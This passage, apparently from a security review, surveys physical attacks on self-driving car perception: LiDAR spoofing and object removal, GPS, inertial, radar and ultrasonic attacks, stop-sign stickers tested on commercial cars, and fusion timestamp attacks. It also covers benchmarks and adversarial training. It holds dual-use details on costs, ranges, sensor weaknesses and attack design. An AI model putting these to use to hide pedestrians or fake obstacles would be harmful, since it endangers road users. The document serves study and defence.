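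Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, placed more than 6,000 points across more than 80 degrees of a VLP-16's view. They could draw a car, a person or a line of text. The typical error was about 10 centimetres for a point within one frame and 35 centimetres for the whole shape from one frame to the next. With that much control, an attacker can supply all the points a real car would return and doesn't need to find a weakness in the classifier. Defences that look for suspiciously sparse objects are much less useful against this attack.

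### What newer LiDARs prevent

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues studied nine LiDAR models and could inject a freely chosen shape only on the VLP-16. Three features of other models hindered the attack. Manufacturers had introduced two of them mainly to stop LiDARs on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other.

Some LiDARs fire several lasers at once. The attacker's beam is wide enough to reach all the receivers together, so the false points appear in groups at the same distance.

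Some lidars vary the time between pulses at random. In one model the interval varied by up to 300 nanoseconds, which can displace a false point by as much as 45 metres. In simulations of these errors, five detectors reported a false vehicle in an average of 16–34% of scenes, compared with 80–100% without random timing.

This protection depended heavily on the training data. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues tested versions of one detector design, PointPillars, trained on five datasets. With random timing, the version trained on Apollo's data accepted the false vehicle in 10% of cases on average, while the version trained on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, accepted it in every case. The nuScenes version reported a vehicle even when only ten of the false vehicle's points remained. This sensitivity helps a car detect distant or half-hidden vehicles, but it also makes the detector more likely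 to accept a false vehicle with few points.

The third feature is pulse fingerprinting. The LiDAR appears to send its pulses in pairs with a varying gap and to accept only returns with the same gap. Random pulses sometimes match by accident, and about 100 false points got through on one model. In the simulations, that level of protection reduced injection success by only 3% on average but removal success by 63%. About 100 points are often enough to fake a car, but displacing that many seldom hides a real one. A more complex fingerprint would need more pulses, but eye safety limits the total laser power.

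Random timing gives only partial protection against flooding, because the flood does not depend on when the LiDAR fires. In the simulations, it reduced the success of removal attacks by 35% on average. In an outdoor test, flooding made Apollo's detector miss five real vehicles for more than ten seconds. Newer sensors make it much harder to create convincing false objects, but an attacker can still hide real ones.

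### Hiding a pedestrian from a moving car

Before 2025, no published LiDAR attack had worked on a vehicle moving faster than about 5 km/h, or from more than 15 metres away. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested removal attacks at up to 60 km/h and 110 metres. A LiDAR emits infrared light, so an infrared camera can find it on an approaching car, and a motor can keep the attacker's laser pointed at it.

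A person drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR along a private road towards a pedestrian who stood two metres to the side of the lane. The attack device stood at the roadside about ten metres from the pedestrian. The researchers made four runs at each speed and measured the share of frames in which the detector missed the pedestrian.

They first flooded a Livox Horizon, a newer LiDAR with random timing but no fingerprinting. For the Hesai AT128, which has fingerprinting, they designed an adaptive attack that concentrates its pulses in the short periods when the LiDAR scans the pedestrian. The table gives the percentage of frames in which the detector missed the pedestrian, with the attacks at 60 km/h:

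| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 50–60 m | 6 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 40–50 m | 11 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| 30–40 m | 0 | 100 | 47 | 87 |
| 20–30 m | 0 | 96 | 51 | 50 |
| 10–20 m | 0 | 85 | 50 | 72 |

A car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, excluding reaction time. It goes from 30 to 20 metres from the object in 0.6 seconds, or six frames at ten frames a second. With 96% of frames lost, as in the Horizon result, a tracker would probably receive at most one detection before the car was too close to stop. Higher speed did not weaken the attack.

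The AT128 figures are harder to interpret. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about as often without the attack as with it, so the 50% "success rate" there shows no effect. The attack clearly worked beyond 40 metres, where a car at 60 km/h could still stop if the pedestrian reappeared. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attribute the weaker results at short range mainly to scans in which their device failed to pick up the LiDAR's pulses and so did not fire. But because the detector performed poorly at short range even without the attack, the experiment cannot show how the attack would affect a LiDAR and detector that work well there.

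In a stationary test on the Hesai XT32, another LiDAR with fingerprinting, the adaptive attack hid a real car 12 metres away in 98% of frames over 15 seconds. Fingerprinting makes hiding objects harder but does not prevent it.

The researchers also attacked a small vehicle driven by Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into it at about 5 km/h when the flood was on. In a separate test at 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped for a false wall and remained stopped for as long as the attack lasted. The false wall required an older LiDAR with a predictable firing pattern. On that sensor, the team could also inject about 1,000 points on average when the wall was 20 to 30 metres from a car travelling at 60 km/h.

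These experiments show that a roadside attack on a fast car is physically feasible, but not that it would work on a commercial robotaxi, which may have unpublished protections. The road was straight and flat, the attackers knew the height of the LiDAR, and the vehicle that drove itself was slow. The purpose-built hardware cost about $2,300, but the team also used over $11,000 worth of general laboratory equipment and a laptop.

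A LiDAR flooded with false pulses may still receive enough information to recover the true reflections. Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* that the true reflection usually reaches the sensor during the attack but is weaker than the false pulses. LiDARs normally keep only the peak they select and discard the rest of the recorded light. In a LiDAR that fires several lasers at once, the attacker's pulses arrive at all the receivers in the same pattern, while true reflections arrive at different times because they come from different objects.

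Subtracting the shared pattern left some attack pulses in place and produced many false detections. Yoshida and colleagues instead trained a neural network to mark the attack pulses, using only simulated data. They tested the method on a LiDAR that they had modified with a manufacturer to provide the full recording. It recovered 92% of hidden vehicles in stationary tests and 73% while driving. To use the method, cars already on the road would need sensors that provide the full recording.

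### The ATLAS benchmark

Most of these studies tested older detectors that process one LiDAR scan at a time. Many newer detectors combine several scans, which could help them ignore a brief false signal or could carry the error forward. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) compared nine detectors under the same simulated attacks.

They made twelve attacked versions of 195 recorded drives from the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of driving data. Each drive lasts about 20 seconds, and the twelve versions together contain more than 460,000 point clouds. Each attacked drive alternates between 32 normal frames and 32 frames scheduled for attack, or about 3.2 seconds of each at ten frames a second.

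Six versions simulate injection. The software copies the LiDAR points of a real vehicle from one drive and places them 15 to 20 metres ahead of the car in another drive. It calculates lines of sight so that false points hide what lies behind them and real objects in front hide false points. The number of false points ranges from 100–200 in the easiest setting for the detector to 500–1,000 in the hardest. The false vehicle either keeps pace with the car or stays at one place on the road while the car approaches.

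The other six versions simulate the removal of points in a sector 10 to 60 degrees wide around a real vehicle. The share of points removed, between 90% and 100%, comes from measurements on the AT128 by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues. Their data also determine how often the simulated device fails to fire, and ATLAS excludes those failures from the success rate.

An injection succeeds in a frame if the detector reports a box that closely matches the false vehicle's box, meaning that the two boxes share at least 70% of their total volume. A removal succeeds if no reported box matches the real vehicle's box that closely.

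The table lists the detectors from lowest to highest mean average precision on ordinary data. This score rises when a detector finds more real objects and reports fewer false ones. The injection column shows results for injecting 500–1,000 points at a fixed place on the road, and the removal column shows results for removal in the 60-degree sector.

| Detector | Scans combined | Score on ordinary data | Injection success | Removal success |
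|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| LoGoNet (with camera) | 1 | 68.6 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Detectors that score better on ordinary data tend to miss fewer real vehicles under removal attacks but accept more false vehicles as real. CenterPoint, the weakest on ordinary data, accepted 32% of false vehicles, compared with 54% for MSF-8f. Under removal attacks, it missed the real vehicle in 77% of attacked frames, compared with 50% for PTT.

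However, the number of scans seems to matter more than the score. DSVT scores almost as well as the best detectors but uses one scan, and its results under attack resemble those of the weaker single-scan models. CenterPoint-4f is a version of CenterPoint that uses four scans instead of one, and this change raised injection success from 0.32 to 0.45 and lowered removal success from 0.77 to 0.59.

The advantage under removal also depends on some points surviving, as 10% do in the 60-degree sector. In the 20-degree sector, the attack removes every point. Earlier scans did not make up for that loss, and all nine detectors missed the vehicle in at least 94% of frames.

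A higher confidence threshold would not reliably remove the false vehicles. For most detectors and settings, at least a fifth of the false detections had confidence scores above 0.7. LoGoNet, which also uses camera images, accepted 37% of the false vehicles even though the simulation added nothing to those images. LoGoNet uses the images to supplement the LiDAR data and does not check whether the two agree.

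Zhang, Panse and colleagues considered two explanations for the higher injection rates. False points might enter a detector's memory and affect its later output, or the cause might be how the detector was trained. Developers often copy the LiDAR points of vehicles from one training scene into another to give the detector more examples. The resulting scene can be physically impossible, with a car visible where a wall should block the view. The detector learns to report pasted vehicles, and an injection attack supplies something very similar.

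The timing of the errors suggests that memory is not the main cause and that these detectors rely mostly on the current scan. When removal began, CenterPoint-4f missed the vehicle in about 47% of frames after a single attacked scan and in about 90% once all four scans were attacked. One normal scan then brought the rate down to about 15%, although the other three scans still contained the attack. PTT, which uses a history of 32 scans, recovered just as abruptly.

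To distinguish further between the explanations, the researchers added a memory module to PHiM, which processes a scan in sectors as the LiDAR turns. The module uses earlier sectors to predict where objects should be, compares the prediction with the new data, and drops doubtful points before detection starts. The researchers trained PHiM with and without the module on 5% of the Waymo data. With the module, its score on ordinary data rose from 49.0 to 54.3, and the success rate of removal attacks in the 60-degree sector fell from 87% to 82%. But the success rate of injection attacks rose in five of the six settings, in one of them from 24% to 30%.

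The module works within a single scan, so errors that build up over several scans cannot explain this rise. Zhang, Panse and colleagues conclude that the training method is the more likely cause. Their argument is reasonable but indirect, because they did not compare the same detector trained with and without pasted vehicles. In the earlier PointPillars results, the choice of training data moved the acceptance rate from 10% to 100%, so training can at least have an effect of this size.

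ATLAS is entirely simulated, and nobody has yet checked its ranking of detectors with a real laser. It also gives the attacker full control over the false vehicle's shape, which Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues achieved on only one of their LiDARs. Its comparison between detectors is therefore more informative than its absolute rates.

### False positions and false motion

Many self-driving cars also use LiDAR to calculate their position, by comparing each scan with a stored map or with earlier scans. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) presents what its developers call the first practical LiDAR spoofing attack on this process in self-driving vehicles. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) uses moving false points in an attack intended to work in any surroundings. In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang and colleagues explain how such an attack makes a car drift within its lane or leave the road. The detector may report every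 nearby object correctly even when the car is wrong about its position on the map.

Satellite navigation is easier to forge than a LiDAR scan because the signals that reach a receiver are very weak. A receiver measures how long signals from several satellites took to arrive, converts each delay into a distance and uses the distances to calculate its position. A timing error of one microsecond changes a distance by 300 metres. *Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) explains that GPS signals lack authentication, so a receiver can lock onto a stronger forgery. An attacker can then gradually shift the calculated position to lead a vehicle to the wrong destination, or force a drone to land by making it register a position inside a no-fly zone. The survey cites an attack on autonomous vehicles with a pen-sized transmitter that cost $223 and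 worked from 40 metres away.

Satellite-navigation spoofing is also common outside the laboratory. Since 2023, airline crews have repeatedly reported it around the eastern Mediterranean, the Black Sea and the Baltic, often near armed conflicts. Receivers on aircraft over Israel have shown positions at Beirut's airport, and ships' tracking systems have placed vessels at airports. Some aircraft have also given false terrain warnings, because the warning system compares the false position with a stored map of the ground. A spoofing transmitter can affect every receiver within range, so a vehicle can get a false position even if nobody has targeted it.

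Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, which helps a vehicle estimate its movement between position fixes. Many contain a tiny mass on springs, and sound at its natural frequency can make the mass vibrate as if the vehicle were moving. Small errors grow quickly, and a constant false acceleration of 0.1 metres per second squared produces a position error of ½ × 0.1 × 10² = 5 metres after ten seconds. Xu and colleagues cite attacks that destabilised and brought down drones from more than five metres away, using equipment that cost between $100 and $1,000. False motion data can also make a camera's stabiliser correct for movement that did not happen, which blurs the image and can make a classifier mislabel an object.

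### Radar, microphones and electromagnetic interference

Most car radars send a wave whose frequency rises steadily and compare it with the reflection. If the frequency rises by 15 megahertz each microsecond, an object 30 metres away returns a wave that is 200 nanoseconds old and therefore 3 megahertz lower than the one the radar is sending. An attacker who transmits a wave with that difference creates a false object at 30 metres. The radar also measures approach speed, so a convincing false object must have a speed that matches its change in distance. Xu and colleagues put the cost of a radar attack above $1,000 and its range above five metres. An attack on ultrasonic parking sensors, which time echoes of sound, costs less than $100 but works only from within five metres.

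If a vehicle accepts spoken commands, an attacker can encode one in ultrasound, which people cannot hear. A microphone's output is not exactly proportional to the sound pressure, and this non-linearity recreates the command at audible frequencies inside the device. The speech-recognition software then receives the command as ordinary recorded speech. Xu and colleagues describe how such a command could give a car a new destination. They estimate that the equipment costs more than $1,000 and has a range of more than five metres, while playing an audible command costs less than $100.

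Electromagnetic interference can reach a sensor's circuits without passing through its lens or microphone. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) directed radio-frequency interference at LiDARs. They found that it could affect the circuit that receives the laser light, the sensors that monitor the device and the parts that steer the beam, even though LiDARs undergo strict testing for electromagnetic compatibility. According to *ATLAS*, the attack injected 16,000 points, more than twice as many as the laser attack on the VLP-16.

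## Whether a wrong detection becomes a wrong action

An attack that fools a detector matters on the road only if it makes the car brake, steer or fail to stop. The tracker, the prediction step, the planner and sensor fusion can each cancel or enlarge the detection error.

### Stop signs that a simulated car still obeyed

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether published attacks that hide stop signs from camera detectors would make a car run the sign. They printed the altered signs at full size, stood them beside a real road and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They ran each detector on the footage to measure its detection rate at each distance. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign and randomly deleted detections of the sign to match those rates. The simulation also ran the rest of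 the driving software, including a Kalman-filter tracker and Apollo's planner.

The five attacks made the detectors miss the sign in 5% to 71% of frames, but the simulated car stopped correctly in every run, at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h), because the tracker always picked up the sign while the car could still brake. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop. The target detector missed one altered sign in 53% of frames overall but still detected it in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres from the sign.

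The overall figures also overstate the attacks' effect. The highest, 71%, is an average over nine distance bands for the YOLOv2 detector. In the five bands beyond 20 metres, YOLOv2 also missed the unaltered sign in every frame. Averaged in the same way, its miss rate without any attack was 66%. The stickers therefore added only about five percentage points, and did so within the last ten metres, where a car at 30 mph can no longer stop in time.

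Wang, Luo and colleagues blamed the zero violation rate on two flaws in the attacks' design. Earlier attackers had optimised their patterns for sign sizes that did not match what a camera records on a real approach, and they had ignored the car's braking distance and tracker. Correcting both flaws raised the violation rate to around 70%. The lack of violations in the first test was therefore due at least partly to poorly designed attacks.

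### Four commercial cars

The same laboratory then tested hiding attacks on production cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four recent models from a list of five brands (Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai) and did not disclose which result came from which car. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs, and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack.

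The researchers reproduced three published attacks and optimised each on two substitute models. They tested each function on the six resulting altered signs, for a total of 30 combinations. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph (8 km/h) on the roof of a car park. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed to react to it.

The attack worked in all three runs for two of the 30 combinations and never worked for the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on models the attackers had not used. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the car that recognised both stop signs and speed-limit signs. None of the six attacks worked on its speed-limit function.

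The published transfer rates did not predict which attacks would work. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while one with a rate of 18.9% produced one of the two perfect results.

Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their findings apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That seems high, because the estimate counts every car sold by five brands, while they tested only one model each from four of those brands. The test covered only what the car displayed and did not measure whether the car or its driver would have failed to brake.

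### Cars that remember signs

Part of the explanation may be that many cars keep signs in memory. Wang, Xie and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. They stored its type and location until they had passed that place, however long that took. An ordinary tracker usually drops an object within about three seconds of last detecting it.

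With this design, one correct detection during the approach defeats a hiding attack, even if the detector misses the sign in every later frame. However, a fake sign has to fool the detector only once.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation. All six attacks also failed on the car without memory, and the car on which two succeeded does remember stop signs. That car may have an unusually weak detector, or the other cars' detectors may differ too much from the substitute models for the attacks to transfer. The researchers call memory a "potential" major factor, and they could not inspect the cars' software.

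### The arithmetic of hiding and faking

Suppose a car has *n* separate moments during its approach at which it could detect and memorise a sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability *p*, independently of the others. Hiding a real sign requires success at every moment:

P(hide) = *p*ⁿ

A fake sign goes unnoticed only if the attack fails at every moment, which has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. So:

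P(fake) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 5, hiding succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, and faking with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%. The table gives results for other values of *p*, again with five moments:

| Success at each moment | Hiding a real sign | Showing a fake sign |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 41.0% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 90% | 59.0% | 99.999% |

If *p* changes along the approach, products of the separate probabilities replace the powers, and an average can be badly misleading. For example, an attack that never works in the far half of the approach and always works in the near half has an average success rate of 50%. Yet it always fails to hide a sign, because the car has already stored the sign from far away, and always succeeds in faking one.

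Both formulas assume that the moments are independent, which is as doubtful here as it is for video frames. If the moments were perfectly correlated, the sticker would work at all five or at none, and with *p* = 0.5 both hiding and faking would succeed 50% of the time. If half of all encounters were like that and the moments were independent in the other half, hiding would succeed in 26.6% of encounters and faking in 73.4%. Positive correlation therefore makes it easier to hide a sign and harder to fake one. However strong the correlation, hiding can never succeed more often than the sticker works at its least effective moment, and faking can never succeed less often than the sticker works at its most effective moment.

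The car-park results suggest that outcomes were strongly correlated, at least between runs. If each run had had an independent 50% chance of success, about three-quarters of the combinations would have given a mixture of successes and failures, but none did. Whether an attack works seems to depend much more on the pairing of sticker and car than on chance. The two successful stickers must also have been very consistent within each run. At 5 mph the last 30 metres take 13 seconds, and a sticker with an independent 95% chance of hiding the sign in each second would hide it for all 13 only about half the time.

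The slow speed also gave the car far more chances to detect the sign than it would have at 30 mph, when it would cover the same 30 metres in 2.2 seconds. If an attack had a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, independently of the other seconds, it would hide the sign throughout 24% of approaches at 5 mph and 79% at 30 mph. The researchers chose 5 mph because it was the car park's speed limit. If their stickers work equally well at both speeds, hiding the sign was considerably harder in this test than it would be on a city street, and 6.67% may be too low.

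Wang, Xie and colleagues also used the formulas to reassess older attacks at speeds of 25 to 35 mph, with memory triggered by between 0.05 and 1 second of detection. Against the models they were designed for, the three hiding attacks had average per-frame success rates of 87%, 57% and 48%. Allowing for memory reduced these to 45%, 7% and 5%. One paper had proposed both a hiding attack and a fake-sign attack. Its hiding attack had about three times the per-frame success rate of its fake-sign attack, but with memory the hiding attack succeeded in 45% of approaches and the fake-sign attack in 88%. The calculation treats frames as independent, so correlation between them would bring these two results closer together.

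The researchers tested only hiding attacks on the cars. They predict that fake signs should be much easier, which is more worrying, but their road tests provide no evidence for or against this. If they are right, defence would also be harder, because the system would have to reject a fake sign at every moment, whereas it needs to detect a hidden sign only once.

### How later stages filter or amplify an error

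Sign memory is a simple case of a general pattern. In their survey of 121 papers, Zhang and colleagues diagrammed how each attack leads from physical interference to a first error, then to later errors, and finally to a collision or needless braking. Each step depends on a condition, and the attack stops if any condition fails. For example, an error in the LiDAR detections reaches the planner only if sensor fusion gives the LiDAR more weight than the camera, and a false object causes hard braking only if it seems close to the car. The diagrams are based on expert judgement rather than measurement, but they show the later steps that an experiment on one component leaves out.

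Ordinary engineering choices can stop an attack even if they were not made for security. Apollo smooths the recorded path of each object before predicting where it will go, and it may skip prediction for an object that is hardly moving. In one published attack, objects placed around a parked car disturbed its detected position enough that a prediction network forecast that the car would pull out. Zhang and colleagues point out that Apollo would not make a prediction for a parked car. Earlier researchers also attacked a neural predictor that Apollo uses only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings, so even a successful attack on it may rarely matter.

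The same components can also amplify an error. A tracker that fills gaps between detections of a real van will do the same for a false one, so a false object detected in most frames can become a continuous track.

A vehicle within about five metres of a modern LiDAR is hard to fake because the attacker must create so many false points. An attacker could instead create a false vehicle further away and move it slightly in each frame, so that its predicted path crosses the car's own and the planner brakes for a conflict several seconds ahead.

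Suppose the false vehicle is 30 metres ahead in the next lane, 3.5 metres to the side. Moving it 12 centimetres sideways per frame, at ten frames a second, gives it an apparent speed of 1.2 metres per second. A three-second prediction then moves it 3.6 metres, into the car's own lane. This requires good control, but in the most precise laser experiments on an older LiDAR, the whole false shape typically shifted by 35 centimetres between frames, about three times the movement needed here. A tracker would have to average over many frames to find a steady drift in such data. Zhang and colleagues consider this route more practical than faking a close vehicle, but they based this on analysis and did not test it with a laser.

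In a test on recorded driving data, researchers changed the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and discarded the car's track. The new track was too short for the prediction software to use, so the car's predicted path disappeared even though the system was still detecting something in the right place. Much the same happened in the Tempe crash without an attacker. An attacker who can only change an object's label may therefore do as much harm as one who can hide the object.

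Errors in the car's own position spread in a similar way, because the software uses that position to place every other object on the map. In another test on recorded data, Zhang and colleagues shifted the car's calculated position by less than a metre. Detection and tracking still worked, but the predictor now forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car.

### When two sensors agree on something false

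Sensor fusion does not always stop an attacker who can reach only one sensor. The frustum attack, for example, injects only LiDAR points but places them where they match the camera image. Position estimates have the same weakness. Shen, Won and colleagues waited until the fusion software relied heavily on satellite navigation, then used spoofed signals to push the calculated position off the road.

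The 3D-printed shapes that evade camera and LiDAR detectors at the same time work without a false signal. Cao, Wang and colleagues (*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, 2021) tested them on the fusion algorithms of open-source driving systems. They also recorded a printed object with a real camera and LiDAR, so the attack went beyond simulation.

Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, propose a spoofing attack in which one device would project an infrared pattern that the camera detects as a pedestrian or car, while another would inject LiDAR points in the same place, so that the two sensors agree. They tested this on 400 recorded scenes from KITTI, a public driving dataset, by adding an image patch and matching LiDAR points 20 to 40 metres ahead of the car. The system reported the false object in 342 scenes (85.5%), slightly more often for cars than for pedestrians.

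Khan and Hasan simulated all of this and built neither device. Timing would be difficult with real hardware, because the two false signals have to land in the same place within one fusion cycle, about a tenth of a second, and a car travelling at 20 metres per second moves two metres in that time. The attacker would also need to know how the car's camera and LiDAR are aligned.

The 85.5% figure is also limited as evidence about fusion because Khan and Hasan do not report how often the LiDAR points would have succeeded without the image patch. In earlier simulations, false vehicles in LiDAR data alone fooled detectors in 80–100% of scenes when the sensor had no timing protection, so the camera part of the attack may have added little. Fusion's protective effect depends on the system rejecting mismatched data, but the experiment shows only that this system accepts matching false data. Half of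 the false pedestrians detected were also marginal, with confidence scores of 0.56 or less against a threshold of 0.5.

### Old data with a new time stamp

Fusion software has to combine measurements from the same instant, so it pairs camera images and LiDAR scans by their time stamps. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) presents DejaVu, an attack on this pairing in which an intruder in the car's internal network sends an old LiDAR scan with a new time stamp. The sensor measured the scene correctly and the detector may interpret the scan correctly, but the scene has since changed.

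They first delayed data in public driving datasets and measured the effect on two detectors that fuse camera and LiDAR data. Both depended mainly on LiDAR. With MVXNet, a LiDAR delay of one frame, about a tenth of a second, reduced the average precision for cars from 84.1 to 9.7, while delaying the camera by as many as five frames made almost no difference. With the newer BEVFusion, a LiDAR delay of one frame reduced the score from 88.8 to 30.5, a camera delay reduced it to 82.2, and delaying both reduced it to 9.6.

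A tracking model showed the opposite pattern. Delaying the camera stream by three frames reduced the model's tracking accuracy for cars from 82.1 to 22.1, while delaying the LiDAR stream had little effect. Delaying both streams equally left the score almost unchanged, so in this case the drop came from the mismatch between the streams rather than the age of the data.

The score could have fallen to 9.7 without nine out of ten cars going undetected, because KITTI's standard test for cars requires the same 70% overlap between boxes as ATLAS. If a car 4.5 metres long has moved one metre since the scan, the overlap is 3.5 ÷ 5.5, or 64%, and the detection counts as an error. A planner might cope with a box that is a metre out of place. The BEVFusion scores are also odd, because a delay of five frames did no more harm than a delay of one, although objects should have moved much further.

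A full driving simulation shows the consequences better. Shahriar and colleagues ran Autoware in a virtual district of Tokyo and sent old scans just before each genuine one was due. In one run, the car failed to register an oncoming truck at a junction and hit it head-on. In another, it braked hard for a vehicle that had already passed. They also built a small network of three single-board computers connected by automotive Ethernet and confirmed that standard software pairs the wrong data when someone alters the time stamps. That network sent one frame per second and had no vehicle attached.

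The attack was not tested on a real car, and it requires access to the car's internal network, such as through a diagnostic port or a flaw in the entertainment system. An attacker with that much access might have simpler options. But attackers can also cause delays from outside the car. Zhang and colleagues cite attacks in which projected images or injected LiDAR points slow the detector's processing, in some cases by more than eight seconds. In their own test on recorded data, a simulated one-second LiDAR delay made BEVFusion miss a vehicle only ten metres ahead.

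### Laboratory curiosity or untested risk

One reading of this record is that the danger is mostly confined to laboratories. Published attacks failed in 28 of 30 combinations on commercial cars, and well-known stop-sign attacks caused no violations in a complete simulated system. Many of the more dramatic results depend on white-box access, simulated signals or an intruder inside the car's network. Real cars also contain trackers, memory and hand-written checks that the experimenters often left out.

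On the second reading, researchers have not tested deployed systems well enough to justify reassurance. Khan, Islam and Hasan reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that only six attacked the fusion stage. Most relied on recorded data or simulation. Sixteen suggested fusion as a defence, often without checking whether it would stop the attack they had demonstrated. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for closed-loop tests on hardware, in which the car's response to an error changes what its sensors record next. Such tests could show that an attack is weaker than its per-frame success rate suggests, or that a small error grows.

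The two sides mostly accept the same results but differ over what kind of attacker to expect. Someone who prints a pattern from a published paper and sticks it on a random stop sign will probably achieve nothing, and the commercial test is good evidence for that. It is much weaker evidence about someone who prepares for a particular model of car. Wang, Xie and colleagues needed a little over two hours per car to try all their signs, and on one car two of the six altered stop signs worked every time. Because the outcomes were repeatable, an attacker with access to the same model could find a sign that works in an afternoon and then use it against other cars with the same software. The improved stop-sign attack also shows that an attack that fails against a full system can succeed once the attacker designs it for that system.

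The evidence is also uneven across kinds of attack. Attacks that hide signs from cameras have been tested on commercial cars and mostly failed. Attacks that remove objects from LiDAR data have been tested on roads at up to 60 km/h, but with research software and a human driver. Coordinated spoofing of a camera and a LiDAR has so far been tested only in simulation. The low success rate of stickers that hide signs is weak evidence of how well these other attacks would work.

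Documented incidents do not settle the dispute. Khan, Islam and Hasan cite 617 crashes of automated vehicles reported to the US road-safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024, but that total covers crashes of every kind and is not a count of attacks. These researchers open with demonstrations and crash totals rather than a confirmed case of someone causing a crash in traffic by deceiving a car's camera or LiDAR, which would be the obvious example.

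People have deliberately interfered with driverless cars in cruder ways. In 2023, activists in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, and the cars stayed where they were until someone removed the cones. The cones were real objects, so the activists did not have to deceive a classifier. The satellite-navigation spoofing already described has also happened, but most reports of it come from aircraft and ships.

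The lack of confirmed attacks on cameras and LiDAR is some evidence that such attacks are rare, since thousands of automated vehicles are on the road and few people seem to have tried. It is weaker evidence that the attacks would fail. A missed pedestrian looks much the same in a car's log whether the detector made an ordinary mistake or an attacker caused it, and an investigator would need the raw sensor data to tell the difference.

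## Making the classifier itself harder to fool

If engineers could build a classifier that was not misled by altered inputs, a car would have much less need for fixed rules that check the classifier or take over from it. Researchers have been trying to build one for more than a decade. Salvatore and colleagues tested an ordinary network that correctly labelled 95% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10. When an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps, the network labelled none of them correctly. Networks trained to resist such attacks do far better, but the same attacker still fools the best of them on about one image in five.

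### Training on attacked images

The most successful repair so far is adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that the software has already attacked. It is a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in *S* of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, δ is the change to the image *x*, *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make, and *L* is the loss for the correct label *y*. The designer looks for weights that minimise the average loss when the attacker chooses the change to each image that gives the highest loss.

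The software takes a batch of training images and runs projected gradient descent (PGD) against the current network to find a harmful change to each one. It then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the altered images correctly. It has to repeat the attack for every batch, because changes that fooled an earlier version of the network may no longer do so.

Adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much compute per training step as ordinary training, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. A one-step attack takes much less compute but can leave the network vulnerable to stronger attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a network trained this way correctly labelled 84.9% of ordinary images but 0% of images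 that stronger attacks had altered by the same amount as in training.

### The best scores and what they cost

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still labels correctly after an attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures it with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the leaderboard in July 2026, when its newest entry dated from 2024.

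Two results from outside that list are useful for comparison. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) trained smaller networks with help from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a network with a billion parameters on about a billion images. The table gives accuracy in per cent. ImageNet is a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

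| Test images and limit per pixel | Network | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Leaderboard's best (2024) | 93.6 | 75.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Smaller network (2026) | 95.1 | 72.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Leaderboard's best (2024) | 78.8 | 62.1 |
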